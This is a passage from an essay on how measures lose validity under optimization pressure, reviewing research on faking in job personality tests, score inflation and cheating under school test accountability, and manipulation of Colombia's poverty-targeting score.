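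The steepest fall comes from a smaller set of data, four samples in which Jeong and colleagues compared employees with hired applicants in 2017. Tett and Simonet report that the correlation with job performance averaged .28 for employees and .08 for applicants, and that the highest correlation in any applicant sample (.19) was below the lowest in any employee sample (.23).

| Comparison | Low stakes | High stakes | Validity kept |
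|---|---|---|---|
| Separate studies (20 low-stakes, 215 high-stakes) | .17 | .13 | 76% |
| Matched samples | .27 | .12 | 44% |
| 80 paired samples, by trait | .05 to .08 higher | | 64–72% |
| Employees and hired applicants, four samples | .28 | .08 | 29% |

Validity falls in all of these comparisons, but the estimated loss ranges from a quarter to nearly three quarters. The two high-stakes figures from Loy and colleagues are almost the same, at .13 and .12, while the low-stakes figures are .17 and .27. Their two estimates of the loss therefore differ mostly because of how valid the tests appeared before anyone used them to hire.

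This could have several causes. The .17 comes from only 20 separate low-stakes studies, so it may reflect an unusual mixture of tests and jobs. The .27 may also be too high. A publisher who tries many scales on employees and keeps the best predictors will keep some that were merely lucky, and their validity would fall in any new sample, whether or not people answered honestly. A designer who chooses an indicator for its excellent validation results runs the same risk even before anyone games it.

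Another explanation is that an employer can rate the performance only of people it has hired. If it hired them for their high scores, those scores cover a narrower range than the scores of all applicants, and a narrower range lowers the correlation. This effect is unlikely to explain the whole gap in the matched samples. For a correlation of .27 to shrink to .12, an employer would have to hire only the top eighth of applicants, chosen by that test alone. Employees were also selected, which narrows the range of their scores too.

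Speer and colleagues found a smaller loss than the matched comparison by Loy and colleagues. The strength of the motive does not explain this, because more than two thirds of the pairs in the Speer study relied on instructions to fake, which usually inflate scores more than a real application does and should therefore produce a larger loss. The study found a loss among both real applicants and instructed participants, including when managers rated performance. The outcomes may account for part of the difference, because the loss in the Speer study varied with the kind of outcome a test had to predict.

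For an employer, the difference between .27 and .12 is considerable. If scores and performance are both normally distributed and the employer hires the top-scoring tenth of applicants, a correlation of .27 yields recruits who perform on average 0.47 standard deviations better than the applicant pool. With a correlation of .12, the gain is 0.21. Using the test is still better than hiring at random, and Speer and colleagues stress that personality tests generally kept useful validity. But an employer who bought the test based on the employees' results would get less than half the expected benefit.

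Loy and colleagues recommend that organisations treat low-stakes evidence as provisional and use it only for interim decisions until they have results from applicants. The two meta-analyses show that conscientiousness loses more under pressure than traits that applicants care less about, so a validation study of employees will exaggerate its advantage over those traits. Neither meta-analysis shows that pressure makes the best test in a low-stakes study the worst in use, although this can happen in the model.

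### The case that faking matters little

Some psychologists accept that applicants fake and see little harm in it. Their strongest evidence is that conscientiousness scores still predict job performance, even though applicants have had decades of opportunity to fake them. Robert Hogan and his colleagues explain this by arguing that people manage their reputations all the time, at work as well as on questionnaires, so a test score predicts how colleagues and customers will see someone. An applicant who can seem cheerful on a questionnaire can probably also seem cheerful at a hotel reception desk, and the hotel doesn't need to know how cheerful they feel.

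This makes the ability to game an assessment part of what the employer is looking for. Tett and Simonet reject this argument but collect a good deal of evidence for it. Applicants who are better at working out what an assessor wants also tend to perform better in the job. Ingold and colleagues found that people who faked more on a personality test received higher performance ratings from their supervisors. Another study linked faking to better sales results, which makes sense if applying for a job is a kind of selling.

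Hogan's group also compared rejected applicants' scores with their scores when they retook the test six months later. Having failed once, they had reason to exaggerate more, but their scores hardly rose. The group concluded that people present themselves in much the same way all the time. But other studies of repeated applications have found sizeable increases. Hogan's applicants may also have concentrated on other tests, such as cognitive ability tests, if they thought these counted for more.

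An experiment by Huber and colleagues shows how a faked score can keep predicting an outcome after it has largely stopped measuring the trait. They analysed answers from 652 of the American workers they recruited online. Participants first reported their school and university grades, helpful and harmful behaviour at work, and other outcomes, and took a short test of how to handle emotional situations. They then filled in a personality inventory covering 15 traits. Some completed it twice, once honestly and once while posing as an ideal job applicant.

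On the Likert version, faking raised scores by an average of 0.81 standard deviations but left the average correlation with the outcomes unchanged at .15. People's honest and faked scores on the same scale correlated at only .32 on average, so someone's faked conscientiousness score contained little information about the conscientiousness they had reported honestly. An employer who looked only at criterion validity would miss this and conclude that faking had done no damage.

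Faked scores were more alike across traits than honest ones, with a single common factor accounting for 61 per cent of the variance in faked scores and 36 per cent in honest ones. Huber and colleagues suggest that this factor includes people's ideas of what a good employee is like, which may help to predict their grades and conduct. When they removed the factor statistically, the average correlation with the outcomes fell from .15 to .01 for faked scores and from .15 to .06 for honest ones. Much of the honest scores' predictive power therefore also came from the common factor.

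The experiment exaggerates the distortion in real applications, because people instructed to fake distort their answers more than most applicants try to. Other participants had a chance of a $10 bonus for having the traits that employers want, but were warned that false answers could disqualify them. Their Likert scores were only 0.13 standard deviations above honest ones. Participants also reported most of the outcomes themselves, although they did so before anyone asked them to fake. The results show that criterion validity can stay stable while construct validity falls severely, but not how often this happens in hiring.

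Tett and Simonet argue that a faked score is a poor hiring tool even if it predicts performance. An employer who wants social skill or job knowledge can test for them directly and measure conscientiousness separately. With a single score that mixes them in unknown proportions, the employer can't tell which one needs attention when predictions start to fail. The mixture may also hurt the employer. In one study, people who faked on a conscientiousness scale were more likely to behave badly at work, and another found no link between image management on a test and retail sales.

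Their other main objection is that the choice to fake stops distinguishing applicants once everyone knows that faking helps. While only some applicants fake, a flattering score sets them apart from the rest. As faking spreads, only the skill of faking still varies. Tett and Simonet cite estimates that about 14 per cent of applicants faked in the 1960s, and 30 and 62 per cent in more recent studies. These studies probably did not all count the same behaviour, so the trend is uncertain. If it is real, a validation study of honest employees or of last decade's applicants will become a worse guide to current applicants over time.

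Whether faking matters therefore depends partly on the reason for choosing the construct. An employer who only wants to predict supervisors' ratings may reasonably accept a score that has come to reflect social skill. Faking is a bigger problem for a designer who picks a construct because it is valuable in itself, since the score can stop tracking that value and still correlate with some convenient outcome.

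### Emotional intelligence measured in three ways

Emotional intelligence is the capacity to recognise, understand and manage one's own and other people's emotions. Employers have measured it with self-ratings, ratings by acquaintances and tests with better and worse answers. Because all three are used under the same construct name, we can compare them to ask how much resistance to optimization pressure depends on the method.

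Self-ratings are easy to inflate. In *Applicant Versus Employee Scores On Self-Report Emotional Intelligence Measures*, Lievens, Klehe and Libbrecht gave a 16-item questionnaire to 109 applicants and 239 employees of a large technology company. The applicants believed it was part of the selection process and learned only afterwards that the company would not use it. They scored 1.12 standard deviations higher than the employees, a gap two and a half times as large as the usual gap between applicants and employees in conscientiousness. Differences in age and sex did not explain the gap, but the employees were volunteers and may have differed from the applicants in other ways.

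The average gap across this and earlier comparisons, most of them experiments in which people only imagined applying for a job, was 0.88. So in this case the experiments did not overstate what real applicants do. The items may be part of the reason, since it is hard to catch anyone lying about "I have good control of my own emotions", and most people would like to believe it of themselves.

An employer who distrusts self-ratings might ask someone who knows the applicant. Personality research seems to support this. Huber and colleagues cite meta-analyses in which ratings by other people predicted performance substantially better than self-ratings. But those results are most useful if the raters have no reason to distort their answers, and an applicant's friend has one. Walker and MacCann (2023), in *Faking Good on Self-Reports Versus Informant-Reports of Emotional Intelligence*, asked 232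 students and volunteers to rate either themselves or a friend. Half of each group answered honestly, and half imagined that the ratings would help decide a job that they or the friend really wanted.

Self-ratings were 1.47 standard deviations higher in the job condition, and ratings of friends were 1.56 higher. Walker and MacCann had expected people to exaggerate more for a friend than for themselves, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant. The experiment shows what people can do when told to imagine a job application. Real referees may behave differently, and a former manager might be more careful than a friend. Still, adding a second rater does little to prevent inflated ratings if that rater wants the same result as the first.

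The third method is an ability test. The best known is the MSCEIT, named after its developers Mayer, Salovey and Caruso. An ability test gives people problems to solve, such as judging how much sadness a face in a picture expresses, instead of asking them how perceptive they are. Applicants who want the job therefore can't raise their scores just by describing themselves favorably.

Day and Carroll (2008), in *Faking emotional intelligence (EI)*, compared the MSCEIT with the EQ-i, a widely used self-report questionnaire. Participants read a job description and took both tests as if they were applying. Two weeks later they retook both and answered honestly. The EQ-i scores changed more. If an employer had hired the top scorers, participants would have had a better chance of selection with their applicant scores than with their honest ones on the EQ-i, but the same chance on the MSCEIT.

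Other evidence is less favourable to the ability test. Accounting students at a Canadian university took the same two tests and changed their scores on both to suit a job description. The researchers concluded that neither test was clearly better for hiring and that both needed revision. A changed score is not necessarily a higher one, since anyone can lower an ability score by deliberately picking bad answers. But problems about emotions have less clear-cut answers than sums, and someone who thinks harder about what a sensible person would say may well score higher. Together, the two results support the claim that an ability test is probably harder to fake than a self-rating but can still be faked.

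The two methods may also measure different things. Lievens and colleagues note that many self-report measures of emotional intelligence overlap considerably with ordinary personality questionnaires. In their data, applicants and employees differed most on using and regulating emotions, the two parts of the questionnaire that most resemble conscientiousness and emotional stability. An ability test is more like a knowledge test. A nurse may know how to calm an angry relative and still lose her temper at the end of a long shift. The ability test would measure her knowledge, but only an honest rating by her or a colleague might show this behavior.

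So the ability test may be harder to inflate partly because it measures a different quality. That is fine for an employer who wants to know whether applicants understand emotions, but the test only partly measures how they usually behave. Because the two tests share a name, this difference is easy to overlook, and a validation study should check what each one correlates with before anyone treats them as substitutes.

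### Formats designed to resist faking

Test designers have also tried to make self-reports harder to exaggerate. In a forced-choice questionnaire, respondents choose between two or more statements that describe different traits and sound about equally attractive, such as "I finish what I start" and "I make friends easily". Because they don't rate each statement separately, applicants can't claim every desirable trait in full.

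The forced-choice format reduces score inflation. *Does Forcing Reduce Faking?* (2019) combined studies that compared forced-choice scores in low-stakes and high-stakes situations, both simulated and real. Overall, scores were only 0.06 standard deviations higher when the stakes were high. In hiring, forced-choice scores were inflated much less than single-statement scores on most traits. Questionnaires were harder to fake when the statements in each set were equally desirable.

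This average makes the format look safer than it is. Applicants who choose a statement about one trait must pass over a statement about another, so they cannot easily raise all their scores at once. The average inflation across traits will therefore stay low even if they raise the few scores that the employer wants to be high. *Does Forcing Reduce Faking?* found more inflation on traits that were highly relevant to the job.

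In a study by Huber and colleagues, participants posed as ideal applicants, and forced choice cut the average inflation in their scores from 0.81 to about 0.28 standard deviations. But cooperativeness scores still rose by 0.76 in the strictest version of the format, compared with 0.97 on the Likert scale. Scores for sensitivity to other people's feelings fell by 0.21, although psychologists class both traits as parts of agreeableness. Participants evidently gave up points on traits that seemed less useful at work. An employer who hired for cooperativeness would still see more than three quarters of the inflation found on the Likert scale.

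The same experiment does not support the expectation that a format with less inflation would predict outcomes better. When people answered honestly, the Likert version and two forced-choice versions all had an average correlation of .15 with the outcomes, so a low-stakes validation would have shown no reason to prefer any of them. When people faked, the correlation was still .15 for the Likert version, but .14 for the stricter forced-choice version and .09 for the looser one. The differences between the formats were not statistically significant.

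The comparison changes when Huber and colleagues remove the factor common to all the traits. The Likert version's correlation then falls from .06 with honest answers to .01 with faked ones, and the stricter forced-choice version's falls from .10 to .07. These correlations are tiny, and the experiment was too small to put much weight on the contrast. Still, it suggests that forced choice preserved more information about individual traits, while the Likert scores kept their predictive power by measuring something else. Whether forced choice worked therefore depends on whether the employer wanted to measure traits or predict performance.

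Earlier research is also inconclusive. Huber and colleagues cite a 2014 meta-analysis in which certain forced-choice tests predicted performance better than ratings of single statements, and a 2018 study in which a Likert version usually did better than a forced-choice version of the same test. Loy and colleagues recommend forced choice as one remedy for the loss they found, but the evidence that it reduces inflation is much stronger than the evidence that it prevents this loss. Dunlop, Xia and Anglim (2025), in *Faking on personality assessments in high-stakes settings*, review a wider range of methods, including warnings, neutrally worded items and game-based tests. They conclude that many involve practical or psychometric trade-offs and ask for larger studies that test real applicants more than once.

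Another approach is the situational judgement test, which describes an incident at work and several possible responses for applicants to rate or rank. To appear conscientious, an applicant has to work out which response a conscientious person would choose, which takes more thought than agreeing with "I am reliable". In an experiment with tests of conscientiousness and agreeableness, scores on situational tests shifted less under faking than scores on Likert or true–false questionnaires. Ranking the responses resisted faking better than rating them in the conscientiousness test, but not in the agreeableness test. As with forced choice, however, resistance to faking did not improve criterion validity. Under faking, the situational tests predicted job performance no better than the simpler questionnaires did.

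This has two plausible explanations. A harder format can introduce noise, because applicants may misunderstand an incident or choose almost at random between two equally attractive statements. The easier format may also gain some predictive power from faking, as it seems to have done in Huber and colleagues' experiment. A designer who measures only how far scores rise under pressure learns how hard the indicator is to inflate, but not how well it tracks the construct or predicts an outcome.

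Biographical questions try to deter faking by asking for facts that someone could check. A former employer can help verify an applicant's answer to "How many jobs have you held in the past five years?" but not to "Do you enjoy staying in one place?" The biographical format alone does not prevent faking, and Huber and colleagues count biographical information among the areas in which researchers have documented substantial distortion and outright lies. The risk of being caught can deter applicants from lying about checkable facts, but only if they believe someone will check.

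School and university grades give an idea of how accurate such answers are. According to a meta-analysis that Huber and colleagues cite, the grades people reported correlated at .84 with those in their school's records. That is high for a self-report, but people on average reported better grades than they had received, and those with low grades gave much less accurate answers. An employer can easily remove most of this problem by asking for the certificate. But grades partly reflect intelligence and the quality of the school, so even if every applicant is honest, a conscientious one from a poor school may lose the job to a careless one from a good school.

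## School achievement under test-based accountability

School tests can help show whether measures of performance withstand optimization pressure better than self-reports do, because a pupil cannot raise a mathematics score by claiming to know algebra. Since the 1980s, American states and cities have increasingly used test scores to reward or sanction schools, and some also use them to decide whether a pupil moves up a year. This is called test-based accountability. Scores on the tests used this way often rose quickly, while scores on other tests of the same subjects usually rose far less. The part of a rise in scores that does not reflect better mastery of the subject is called score inflation.

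Specialists in educational testing concluded from this, as psychologists did from job applicants, that validity evidence gathered when stakes are low is inadequate to support using tests for accountability (*Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 16*, 2026, a handbook chapter on accountability).

### How teaching moves towards the test

A test covers only a sample of its subject. Suppose that school mathematics consists of ten equally important topics and that the yearly test covers four of them. As long as nobody prepares for the test, four topics are enough to estimate achievement in all ten, because pupils who are good at one topic tend to be good at the others. But that correlation depends on teachers covering all ten. If teachers learn from past papers which four topics come up and spend more lessons on those, pupils might gain 0.5 points on each of the four and lose 0.2 on each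 of the other six. The test would then show an average gain of 0.5 points per topic, while the average gain across the whole subject would be only 0.08.

*Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) describes this with two weights for each skill. The test weight is how much the score changes when performance on that skill changes (mathematically, the partial derivative of the score). The inference weight is the skill's importance to the conclusion people want to draw from the score. In the example, each tested topic has a test weight of a quarter and an inference weight of a tenth, and each untested topic has a test weight of zero. Scores can become inflated wherever the two weights differ.

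Koretz and Béguin call the shift of lessons towards tested topics "reallocation". Pupils taught this way know the four tested topics better, and a score for any one of them would be accurate. The error arises only when someone treats the total score as a measure of overall mathematics achievement.

Coaching goes further and exploits details of the test that are irrelevant to the conclusions people draw from it. Questions on Pythagoras' theorem usually have whole-number answers, so a preparation book for the Massachusetts test advised pupils to memorise the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13. A pupil who has done so can find the third side of many triangles in the exam but few outside it, so even the score for that single topic is misleading. Scoring guides can be exploited in a similar way. One teacher told researchers that only what is in the rubrics gets done.

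Both practices depend on tests repeating similar questions from year to year. Test developers sometimes do this because they lack time, money or imagination, but they also do it on purpose, to make results easier to compare across years. This is good practice when nothing is at stake, since it removes noise. Once schools have something to gain, teachers can use the repetition to work out what to prepare students for.

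### Audit tests in Kentucky, Texas and Chicago

To measure score inflation, researchers compare gains on the rewarded test with gains on an audit measure. They usually use the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test taken by samples of pupils in every state, with no rewards for them or their schools. Each pupil answers only some of the questions, so NAEP can cover more of a subject than a test that everyone takes in full. Pupils may not try very hard on it, but this hardly affects the comparison of gains if their effort is equally low each time.

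Kentucky introduced its state test, KIRIS, in 1992 and promised teachers money if results improved. The test relied heavily on written answers, which many reformers expected to be harder to coach than multiple-choice questions. In the 1998 RAND report *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System*, Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron examined how far the large gains represented real learning. Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-grade reading scores rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation on KIRIS but not at all on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). In mathematics, the gains on KIRIS between 1992 and 1996 were roughly four times those on NAEP.

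Kentucky's teachers similarly attributed the initial gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge or skills, according to *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996). The state legislature had replaced KIRIS by 1998, after complaints that its scores were not accurate enough for accountability and did not allow comparison with the rest of the country (Education Week, 2001).

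In Texas, pupils had to pass the state test, TAAS, to graduate from high school, and the results affected how teachers and principals were evaluated. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared fourth-graders in 1994 with fourth-graders in 1998. Depending on the ethnic group, reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on TAAS but by 0.13 to 0.15 on NAEP, a national test, and much of the NAEP rise also occurred in the rest of the country. The gap between white and black pupils shrank substantially on TAAS and grew slightly on NAEP, and by 1998 it was about half as large on TAAS as on NAEP.

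This last result could have a cause other than coaching. If the test was too easy for some pupils, those near the maximum could not gain much, and the others would appear to catch up. But teachers in low-scoring schools also reported more test preparation than others did. In terms of the model, gaming was probably most intense where achievement was lowest, which damages a ranking most.

A smaller study by Klein and colleagues suggests how much damage was done. A few weeks after about 2,000 fifth-graders at 20 Texas schools had taken TAAS, the researchers gave them other tests in science and mathematics.

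| Correlation between | Pupils | School averages |
|---|---|---|
| Written-answer maths test and hands-on science test | .53 | .71 |
| TAAS maths and written-answer maths test | .46 | .02 |
| TAAS maths and share of poor pupils | −.08 | .13 |
| Written-answer maths test and share of poor pupils | −.10 | −.72 |

*In the "Pupils" column, poverty means taking part in the subsidised lunch programme.*

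Correlations between school averages are normally higher than those between pupils, because averaging removes noise. But the correlation between TAAS and the other mathematics test was a tolerable .46 for pupils and only .02 for school averages. Validating TAAS on individual pupils would have missed this difference, yet the state used the test to judge schools. With only 20 schools, chance alone could produce .02 even if the true correlation were as high as about .45. The schools were also not a representative sample, and Klein and colleagues were reluctant to generalise from them. Even so, a designer should check an indicator at the level where it will be used.

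From 1996, Chicago put schools on probation if fewer than 15 per cent of their pupils reached national norms in reading, and teachers at those schools could lose their jobs. Pupils in the third, sixth and eighth grades had to reach a minimum score to move up a grade. Jacob (2002), in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, used pupils' individual records to predict what scores would have been without the policy. By 2000, actual scores on the rewarded test were about 0.30 standard deviations above the prediction in mathematics and 0.20 above it in reading. Scores did not rise similarly in other large Midwestern cities.

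Chicago's pupils also took a state exam, and their scores on it did not jump in the same way. The state exam was an imperfect check because Illinois had begun using it in 1995 to put weak schools on a watch list. Earlier preparation may have inflated the scores, and schools may have lost interest in the exam when the city chose another test. Jacob's comparison of individual questions is therefore more persuasive. Chicago gave the same version of the rewarded test in 1994, 1996 and 1998. The share of correct answers rose by 3.9 percentage points on basic mathematics questions, such as computation, and by 1.7 points on complex ones, such as word problems and estimation. Basic skills made up a large part of the rewarded test and mattered less in the state exam, so teachers had evidently shifted their lessons toward those skills.

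In reading, by contrast, pupils improved about equally on every type of question, but by 6.7 points on the last fifth of the test and 3.6 on the first fifth. Jacob attributes the larger gain at the end to stamina, as pupils with more at stake kept concentrating. Extra effort inflates the gain because it raises scores without any extra learning. It also means the earlier scores understated what pupils could do. Performance tests can therefore be wrong even without stakes, in the opposite direction from a questionnaire.

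Schools also changed who took the test and what they taught. The share of pupils in special education rose from 11.6 to 13.9 per cent, and many of these pupils' scores did not count. Scores in science and social studies, which carried no consequences, rose only a quarter to a half as much as those in mathematics and reading.

### How answer patterns revealed cheating

Teachers can also change pupils' answers. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt searched Chicago's test records for classrooms where this had probably happened. A teacher who corrects answer sheets in a hurry is likely to fill in the same run of answers for many pupils, so they looked for blocks of identical answers within a class, especially among pupils who got hard questions right and easy ones wrong. Pupils with a good teacher may also share many correct answers, so they also checked whether a class's scores rose sharply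 one year and fell back the next. When the city retested a selection of classes under supervision, the suspected classes lost much of their gain, while classes with large gains but ordinary answer patterns kept theirs.

Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4 to 5 per cent of elementary classrooms each year, and that relatively small changes in incentives strongly affected its frequency. But they also estimated that the increase in cheating explained only a tiny part of the rise in Chicago's scores after 1996, so most of the inflation must have come from people following the rules. Better exam supervision would stop the cheating but not reallocation or coaching.

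### How much of the gain was real

Accountability produced some real gains as well as inflation. In Texas, fourth-grade mathematics scores on NAEP rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations between 1992 and 1996, considerably more than in the country as a whole. Another RAND team, led by David Grissmer, had concluded earlier in 2000 that Texas did better on NAEP than other states after accounting for differences between their pupils. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* presented this work and the paper by Klein and colleagues as seemingly contradictory. But Grissmer's team mainly compared Texas with other states, while Klein and colleagues examined whether NAEP scores confirmed the gains on TAAS, so Texas could have had good schools even if its TAAS scores were inflated.

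Researchers at Columbia Business School used differences between states to isolate the effect of pressure under No Child Left Behind, the 2002 federal law that required yearly tests and sanctions. Each state set its own pass mark, so a school on the borderline in one state would almost certainly have passed or failed in another. When the researchers compared schools under different amounts of pressure, they found that pressure had neutral or positive effects on pupils' gains on low-stakes exams in reading, mathematics and science. Teachers without tenure also worked longer hours under pressure. These results do not suggest that schools raised scores by neglecting general skills, although an average effect can hide losses in some schools.

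reardon, Ho and Min found in *Two Watches* (2026) that state tests and NAEP have diverged less in recent years than they did in Kentucky and Texas in the 1990s. They compared two-year changes in scores from 2009 to 2024, excluding the pandemic years, in all the states where the state test had stayed the same. State scores improved by about 0.05 standard deviations more than NAEP scores in each two-year period. Over ten years, this would add up to 0.25 standard deviations, about the effect of small classes on reading in a well-known Tennessee experiment. Score inflation could explain the gap, but so could real progress on material that states teach and NAEP does not emphasise, and the paper does not try to separate the two.

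Inflated state test scores still contain information. After allowing for errors in linking one year's test to the next, reardon and colleagues estimated a correlation of 0.74 to 0.83 between true changes on state tests and on NAEP. NAEP has the smaller bias but tests only about 1,750 pupils per state, grade and subject, so its two-year changes are noisy. In data from 2015 onwards, the typical error in estimating a state's true progress on NAEP was 0.087 standard deviations using the raw state result and 0.047 using the raw NAEP result. Combining the two and pulling extreme values towards the average reduced the error to 0.027. Most of this improvement comes from pulling in the extreme values, since by the paper's formulas, doing that to the NAEP result alone would give an error of about 0.030. The rewarded test therefore needs to be checked against an audit measure, but adds little to the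 accuracy of a good one.

### Building the audit into the test

Separate audit tests have practical faults. NAEP, for example, does not cover every grade or year and gives no results for individual schools, and critics can always object that it measures something slightly different from the high-stakes test. Koretz and Béguin therefore proposed a self-monitoring test, in which the high-stakes test includes audit questions that are harder to prepare for. Some would cover topics that the test usually leaves out, to detect reallocation. Others would ask about a familiar topic in an unfamiliar form, to detect coaching. For example, if the test always shows graphs with positive slopes, an audit question might show one with a negative slope. A school whose pupils do well on the usual questions and much worse on the audit questions probably has inflated scores.

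Some evidence suggests that form matters this much. Koretz and Béguin cite a 2004 study of mathematics questions from the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate schools, which found that questions sharing both content and style with earlier ones were generally easier than questions sharing only content.

The main difficulty is deciding when to add the audit questions. If designers include them from the test's first year, nobody has had a chance to prepare, so their initial difficulty relative to the ordinary questions is known. But the designers must guess which patterns teachers will exploit. If they wait two or three years, they can read the preparation books and target those patterns precisely. By then, however, coaching may have made the ordinary questions look easier, including those repeated each year to keep the scale constant. Without the original baseline, the audit will probably underestimate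 inflation in the state as a whole, though it can still show which schools have more inflation than others. Koretz and Béguin also describe combining early and late audit questions, and a version in which pupils in another state answer both audit and ordinary questions to provide the missing baseline.

Teachers would eventually study the audit questions as well. Varying the questions protects against this, because preparing for any one pattern then helps little. Because the questions require different knowledge, the easiest way to prepare for all of them is to teach the subject.

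*Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* reports the first three trials, which used mathematics tests in three grades. The trials tested whether audit questions could detect score inflation in settings where earlier research had already documented it. The questions behaved as expected in many cases, despite features of the trials that made inflation harder to find, described in the article as severe conservative biases. This evidence is encouraging but limited, since detecting known inflation is easier than finding out whether a state has any. Koretz wrote in 2020, in a passage reproduced by Nonpartisan Education Review, that the few attempts to redesign tests against inflation "have not affected practice".

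### Holding schools accountable for character

Reformers who worried that tests narrowed teaching wanted schools to get credit for pupils' other qualities, such as self-control and persistence. These qualities predict how well pupils do at school and later, and a short questionnaire can measure them cheaply. The federal Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015 increased interest in the idea by requiring states to judge schools on at least one indicator besides the traditional academic ones.

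*Measurement Matters* (2015), by the psychologists Angela Duckworth and David Yeager, reviewed the available measures of personal qualities such as grit and growth mindset and concluded that none was ready for comparing schools for accountability. Duckworth and Yeager's own research had done much to make these qualities popular. Pupils can exaggerate on a questionnaire, as job applicants do, and teachers could encourage them to. Questionnaires may also miss changes over a single school year, the period on which a school would be judged.

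Their most distinctive objection was reference bias, which occurs when people judge themselves by different local standards. A girl who does an hour of homework a night may call herself hard-working if her friends do twenty minutes, and lazy if they do two hours. If a school persuades all its pupils to work harder, their standards may rise along with their habits, and their ratings may stay the same or fall. This can happen even when every pupil answers honestly. A validation study within one school would miss it, because pupils there share roughly the same standard.

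*Promise and Paradox* (2016), by Martin West and colleagues, reports a pattern in Boston that fits this explanation. Eighth-graders who rated themselves higher on self-control and persistence had better attendance and larger gains in test scores. But pupils at popular charter schools, which are publicly funded, run independently of the district and often known for strict discipline, rated themselves lower than pupils elsewhere. These schools had admitted pupils by lottery, so the researchers could compare lottery winners with similar pupils who lost. Winning a place raised mathematics scores and lowered self-ratings of character. The pupils' results are hard to reconcile with the possibility that strict schools weaken self-control. An accountability system based on the ratings would have penalised these schools.

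A larger 2022 investigation by Benjamin Lira and colleagues, including Duckworth and Yeager, supports the same reading. Across three studies of about 230,000 adolescents, those with higher-achieving schoolmates rated their own self-regulation lower and held higher standards for it. A task that measured pupils' behavior showed no such difference in self-regulation.

Duckworth and Yeager did not recommend such tasks for accountability either. In one, pupils can work through dull arithmetic problems or switch to games and videos, and the computer records how long they keep working. These tasks partly measure other things, such as skill at arithmetic, and pupils' results change with practice. A school under pressure could have pupils rehearse the task, much as Massachusetts pupils rehearsed their triangles, and the score would then be a poor guide to whether they finish their homework.

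California came closest to trying the questionnaires. In 2013, the CORE districts, a group of school districts there that included Los Angeles, obtained a waiver from parts of No Child Left Behind. They designed their own index of school quality and planned to base 8 per cent of it on pupils' reports of four qualities: self-management, belief that ability can grow, confidence in their own success, and awareness of other people. Several hundred thousand pupils took part in a field test in 2015.

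West's analysis of the Californian field test for the Brookings Institution found less sign of reference bias than his Boston study did. Pupils' answers correlated with their grades and test scores, and these correlations were not noticeably weaker across all schools than among pupils at the same school, as they should have been if standards had differed greatly between schools. Most of the Californian schools were ordinary district schools, whose expectations may have varied less than those of Boston's charter schools. Reference bias may therefore be modest in many comparisons but serious in those that involve an unusually demanding school.

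But the field test was low-stakes, so it could not show how schools would respond once the answers counted. Duckworth resigned from an advisory role in the project, saying she could not support using the measures to evaluate schools. The federal waivers ended in 2016 under the new law, before the questionnaires had been used for accountability for long.

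## Poverty measured by possessions and phone use

Many governments want to give aid to poor households but cannot observe their income. In poorer countries, most families farm or work informally and have no tax record of their income. *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests* (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual substitute, a proxy-means test. Every few years, interviewers go door to door asking about things such as the roof, the toilet, the refrigerator and the number of children. A formula predicts each household's income from the answers, and households with a low enough prediction qualify for aid. Statisticians usually derive the formula from a smaller survey that also recorded income or spending, so they choose and weight the indicators by how well they predicted poverty when the answers did not affect who got aid.

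### Why a cutoff rewards small lies

Suppose a score runs from 0 for the poorest households to 100 for the richest, and households with 47 points or fewer get free health insurance. Brick walls add 18 points, a refrigerator 9 and a television 6. A household with 50 points can qualify by hiding its television at a neighbour's house during the interview. A household with 30 points qualifies anyway, and one with 85 would have to conceal most of what it owns, including its brick walls, which it can't hide.

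In the fitness model, every extra point earned the same reward, so everyone had a reason to inflate their score. Here the incentive is strongest for families slightly above the cutoff, so manipulation leaves a trace in the distribution of scores. Without manipulation, there should be about as many families with 48 points as with 46, because an administrator picked the cutoff and poverty doesn't change abruptly there. If many families have moved from just above the cutoff to just below it, scores will pile up below it and leave a gap above it, a pattern economists call bunching.

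### Colombia's score before and after officials learned the formula

Colombia's Census of the Poor, which began in 1994, used the scale and cutoff in this example. Urban families with 47 points or fewer could get subsidised health insurance and, later, help with housing, education and food for the elderly. The central government wrote the questionnaire and the scoring program, but each municipality ran its own interviews and entered its own data. Some time after July 1997, the government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet.

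In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2010), Camacho and Conover examined the records of about 18 million people in urban areas. Until 1997, the distribution of scores showed no clear break at the cutoff of 47. From 1998, far fewer people scored just above the cutoff than just below it, and the gap grew until the census ended in 2003.

Colombia's 1999 recession does not explain why the break falls at 47, although it might have pushed many families into poverty. Camacho and Conover also applied the formula to household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, which served as an audit measure because their answers did not decide anyone's benefits. They found no break in any of these surveys. The formula's arithmetic did not cause the break either, because the roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers produce no jump at the cutoff.

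Bunching shows that someone manipulated the scores but not who did it. Families could have lied, and some reportedly hid their belongings or borrowed one another's children for the interview. Interviewers could have sold favourable answers. Camacho and Conover found strong signs that officials were involved. When they recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, most matched, so whoever cheated had generally changed the answers rather than the scores. About 415,000 people belonged to groups of families with suspiciously similar answers, and 97 per cent of them scored below 47, compared with half of the people in the 1993 survey. In one municipality, the records for a single day included some 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods who all scored 31 and had the same schooling, earnings, possessions, supervisor, coordinator and data entry clerk.

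Those 45,000 people would not show up as bunching, because a score of 31 is far below the cutoff. A test for bunching can catch careful cheats who move a score by a few points, but it misses those who copy one convenient set of answers for everybody. Searching for repeated answers detected that kind of copying here, as it did in Jacob and Levitt's study of Chicago classrooms.

Local politicians had a motive to change scores, since people who gained health insurance might vote for the mayor's party. In the six months before an election, the break at 47 was larger in municipalities where the previous mayoral race had been closer. In other months, Camacho and Conover found no such relationship. They also found that municipalities conducted unusually many interviews around elections before the formula was known, when many people thought an interview was enough to qualify. Once officials had the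 formula and residents understood that they needed a low score, changing scores became the better way to win votes.

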